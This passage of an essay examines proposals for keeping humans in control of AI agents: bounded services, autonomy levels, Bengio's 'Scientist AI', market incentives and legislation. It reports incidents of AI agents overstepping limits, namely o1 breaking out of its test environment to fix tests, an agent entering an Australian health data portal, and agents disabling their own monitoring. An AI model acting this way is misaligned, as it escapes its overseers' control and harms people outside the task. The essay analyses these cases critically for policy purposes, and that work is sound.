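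His example is medical research. A superintelligent agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. But cancer research already consists of separate jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, choosing which projects to fund and treating patients. Different systems could do these jobs and check each other's proposals, while people kept control of funding, trials on patients and treatment. Finding out what people want is part of the work, so human oversight would not be a needless delay.

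Drexler answers the argument about speed by separating tactics from strategy. A missile defence system or a trading program has to act faster than a person can, so competition will favour machine control. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a machine that could make an excellent decision could just as well suggest several excellent options. People can also approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses, as US nuclear planners have done.

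Many of Drexler's services are agents in the textbook sense, so his disagreement with Branwen is narrower than it first appears. A driving service, for example, perceives the road and steers. Drexler wants such agents to have bounded tasks, and he objects to giving a single agent every ability and an open-ended goal.

His argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services has held up poorly. A single language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and a developer can turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software and running it in a loop. Companies can still sell that model in limited roles, but they now have to choose to add the limits.

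Drexler wrote that people want general agents so much that such agents will probably be built unless somebody actively prevents it. He also wrote that advanced services would make them easier to build.

### Where to draw the line

Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a limit that developers could observe. They divide systems built on AI models into five levels:

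| Level | What the model does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces an output that doesn't affect what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Chooses between paths that a programmer has written | How each path works |
| Tool call | Determines how to run a function, including its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
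| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

The paper examines how giving up human control affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits increase with autonomy, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and needs less guidance. But the risks to safety, security and privacy also increase. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around such a barrier in a way nobody foresaw.

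They support their case for human control with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error.

Programming agents routinely write and run new code, so the table alone would put many ordinary products in the forbidden category. The paper's definition is narrower and covers only agents that can run their code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a sealed-off copy of a project therefore doesn't count, whatever it writes. A Waymo taxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but it also falls below the top level because it doesn't write its own software on the road. The proposal would therefore let machines do a great deal without human direction, as long as they stay within predefined constraints.

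That makes the rule easier for companies to accept. The rule is also less protective than the title suggests, because an agent can do damage with functions that its developer meant it to have. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that could empty a bank account it has access to. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy, but they based this on an analysis of published claims and examples and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

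### A machine that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would change how the AI itself is designed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without having goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by working out how probable each answer is across those theories.

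Suppose somebody asks whether an agent's planned action will cause serious harm. Under a theory with a probability of 0.9, the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent. Under a rival theory with a probability of 0.1, it is 20 per cent. The Scientist AI would report the weighted average, about 2.1 per cent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20). A machine that relied only on the most probable theory would report 0.1 per cent. If people had set a limit of 1 per cent, the Scientist AI would block the action and the overconfident machine would allow it.

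Russell also relies on uncertainty, but his machine is uncertain about what people want and uses that to decide when to consult them. Bengio's machine is uncertain about how the world works and leaves decisions to others, so it has no occasion to override anyone unless people use it to block another machine's actions.

Answers can change the world too. A forecast that a candidate will win an election might help the candidate win. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the machine predict events in an imaginary world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. They also expect more computing power to make the machine safer, because its training would have a single best solution and more computing power would bring it closer to that solution.

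The proposal was a research plan with an obvious weak point, which the paper acknowledges. Anyone could turn the machine into an agent by asking it how best to achieve some goal, doing what it suggested, telling it what happened and asking again. Karnofsky left this step to people, but a short program could do it.

Bengio and colleagues don't expect companies to choose the safer machine on their own, because competition favours more autonomous systems. They argue that only global coordination can solve the problem, but hope that agreement would be easier if a safe machine could provide many of the same benefits. Using the machine as a guardrail has better commercial prospects, because a company could keep selling agents. But somebody has to decide how much risk the guardrail allows, and a company that loses sales whenever it blocks an action has reason to raise the limit, say from 1 per cent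 to 3.

### What developers chose

Developers have mostly chosen agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that OpenAI released an agent that operates a web browser in January 2025 and one that does complex programming tasks that May. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, says developers build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. It adds that developers may get agents even without trying, because training AIs on harder problems leads them to take initiative. For instance, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

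The tasks that agents can complete are quickly getting longer. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks had been about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

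This weakens Drexler's division between tactics and strategy. Someone who delegates an hour's work still decides what to do next several times a day, while someone who delegates a 27-hour task also hands over choices about design and priorities that a manager might once have made. But a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave a machine unsupervised unless someone can easily tell whether it succeeded.

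Google DeepMind's experience suggests that people remain involved even when agents write most of the code. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of the company's production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. It is unclear from the figure whether people stayed involved because they improved the result, because the models weren't yet good enough, or because company rules required it. If the models were the obstacle, the 88 per cent should fall as they improve. In late November, the company's AI chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, so this may already be changing.

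Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would expect people to still be needed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, Branwen's bottleneck will last longer than a calculation of speed suggests, because a hospital or ministry can't reorganise itself every 3.6 months. That would give governments time to act, but it wouldn't by itself lead anyone to decline autonomy, because organisations could still adopt agents slowly.

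Users can also drift into giving up control as a group. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that suit each person leave everyone worse off. Suppose 100 analysts each add one AI-written report to a shared database. Checking a report takes its author 1 unit of time, and an unchecked report does 3 units of harm, spread evenly over all 100 analysts. An analyst who skips the check saves 1 unit and suffers only 0.03 units of the resulting harm. If everyone skips it, each analyst saves 1 unit and loses 3. Better information about AI's mistakes wouldn't change this, because each analyst already knows how much time and harm are involved. Hila proposes shared norms that commit people to checking. The work is theoretical and doesn't establish how common such situations are.

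### What the incidents would have required

Some agents have already gone beyond what their developers intended. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one case, an agent got into an Australian government health data portal in June, and the government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* then reported two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them.

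Russell's approach would have required an agent that treated the monitoring as evidence of what people wanted, like the neat pile of papers in the earlier example. Such an agent would have been unsure whether its instructions covered the monitoring and should have asked, but this works only if the agent really is unsure.

Shneiderman would have kept the monitoring and its records where the agent could not change them. These safeguards work whatever caused the behaviour, which is useful here because OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Publishing the cases is also a step towards reporting failures and near misses, as he recommends, though a company that chooses what to publish is not an independent overseer.

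The Australian case fits Jordan's concerns best. The people whose data the portal held were not OpenAI's customers, so a better control panel or an agent more attentive to its user might not have protected them. They needed rules between organisations, such as a duty to report a breach promptly and pay for the damage.

### Would deferential agents sell?

Russell's design should sell well when the machine's mistakes harm the user. In the off-switch game, a well-timed question is worth more to the user than the time it takes. A competing product that never asks is worse, and should sell less well once customers have enough experience to notice.

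The market works against deference when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose an agent earns its user $10 a job, but one job in ten does $200 of damage to a stranger. A careful agent spends $2 on each job checking for this and turns down the harmful ones:

| Agent | User's average gain per job | Average harm to strangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Checks first | $7 | $0 | $7 |

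Customers will buy the agent that goes ahead if they don't have to pay for the damage it causes. If the law makes them pay and they are always caught, that agent loses them $10 a job, so they will buy the careful one. If they are caught only some of the time, they will still buy the careful agent as long as the chance of being caught is above 15 per cent. So a developer's reason to build Russell's machine depends partly on the audit trails and investigators that Shneiderman wants.

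Hadfield and Koh describe another difficulty, which arises when agents bargain for their owners. An owner can gain from an agent that is less eager to reach a deal than the owner is. But suppose two agents have to divide $100, and each owner would accept $50 but tells the agent to refuse anything below $60. The agents can't agree, and both owners get nothing. Under Russell's first principle, each agent would share its owner's preferences, but neither owner wanted that. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" because designers can choose a machine's preferences much more freely than an employer can choose an employee's.

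In 2022, Russell estimated that general-purpose AI able to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion, which helps explain why he thought its momentum looked unstoppable. He still expected industry to support strict standards early on, because one company's failure could damage all the others. He cited the automatic checks that phone apps must pass. But researchers would first have to agree on designs so that governments knew what to require.

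He was less hopeful about enforcement. Somebody could remove the safeguards and release a dangerous system, as criminals already do with malicious software, and governments have not solved that problem. The comparison with phone apps is also limited, because a phone maker can refuse to install an app that fails its checks, but nobody can block a model that anyone can download and modify.

In October 2025, Russell signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. He described this as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The position is consistent with his technical work, since it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also implies that he doesn't expect market forces alone to favor provably beneficial machines.

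### Legal limits

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. Reason magazine attacked it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

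The companies favour lighter rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that Anthropic circulated a bill under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

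Perplexity also doesn't measure autonomy. A model has the same score whether it suggests emails for a person to send or sends them itself. Limiting ability may still be useful, because a weak agent can do less damage, but it would not preserve the choice between a tool and an agent.

A government could instead restrict particular actions, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It could require a person's approval before an AI system moves large sums of money or changes a patient's prescription, without defining autonomy. Competitors in the same country would face the same delay, so none would lose customers to a rival that skipped the approval, though firms abroad might still gain an advantage. The law would have to cover few enough actions for someone to consider each one. Users of Claude Code already approve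 nearly all of its requests, so a law that required hundreds of approvals a day would give people little more control than they have now.
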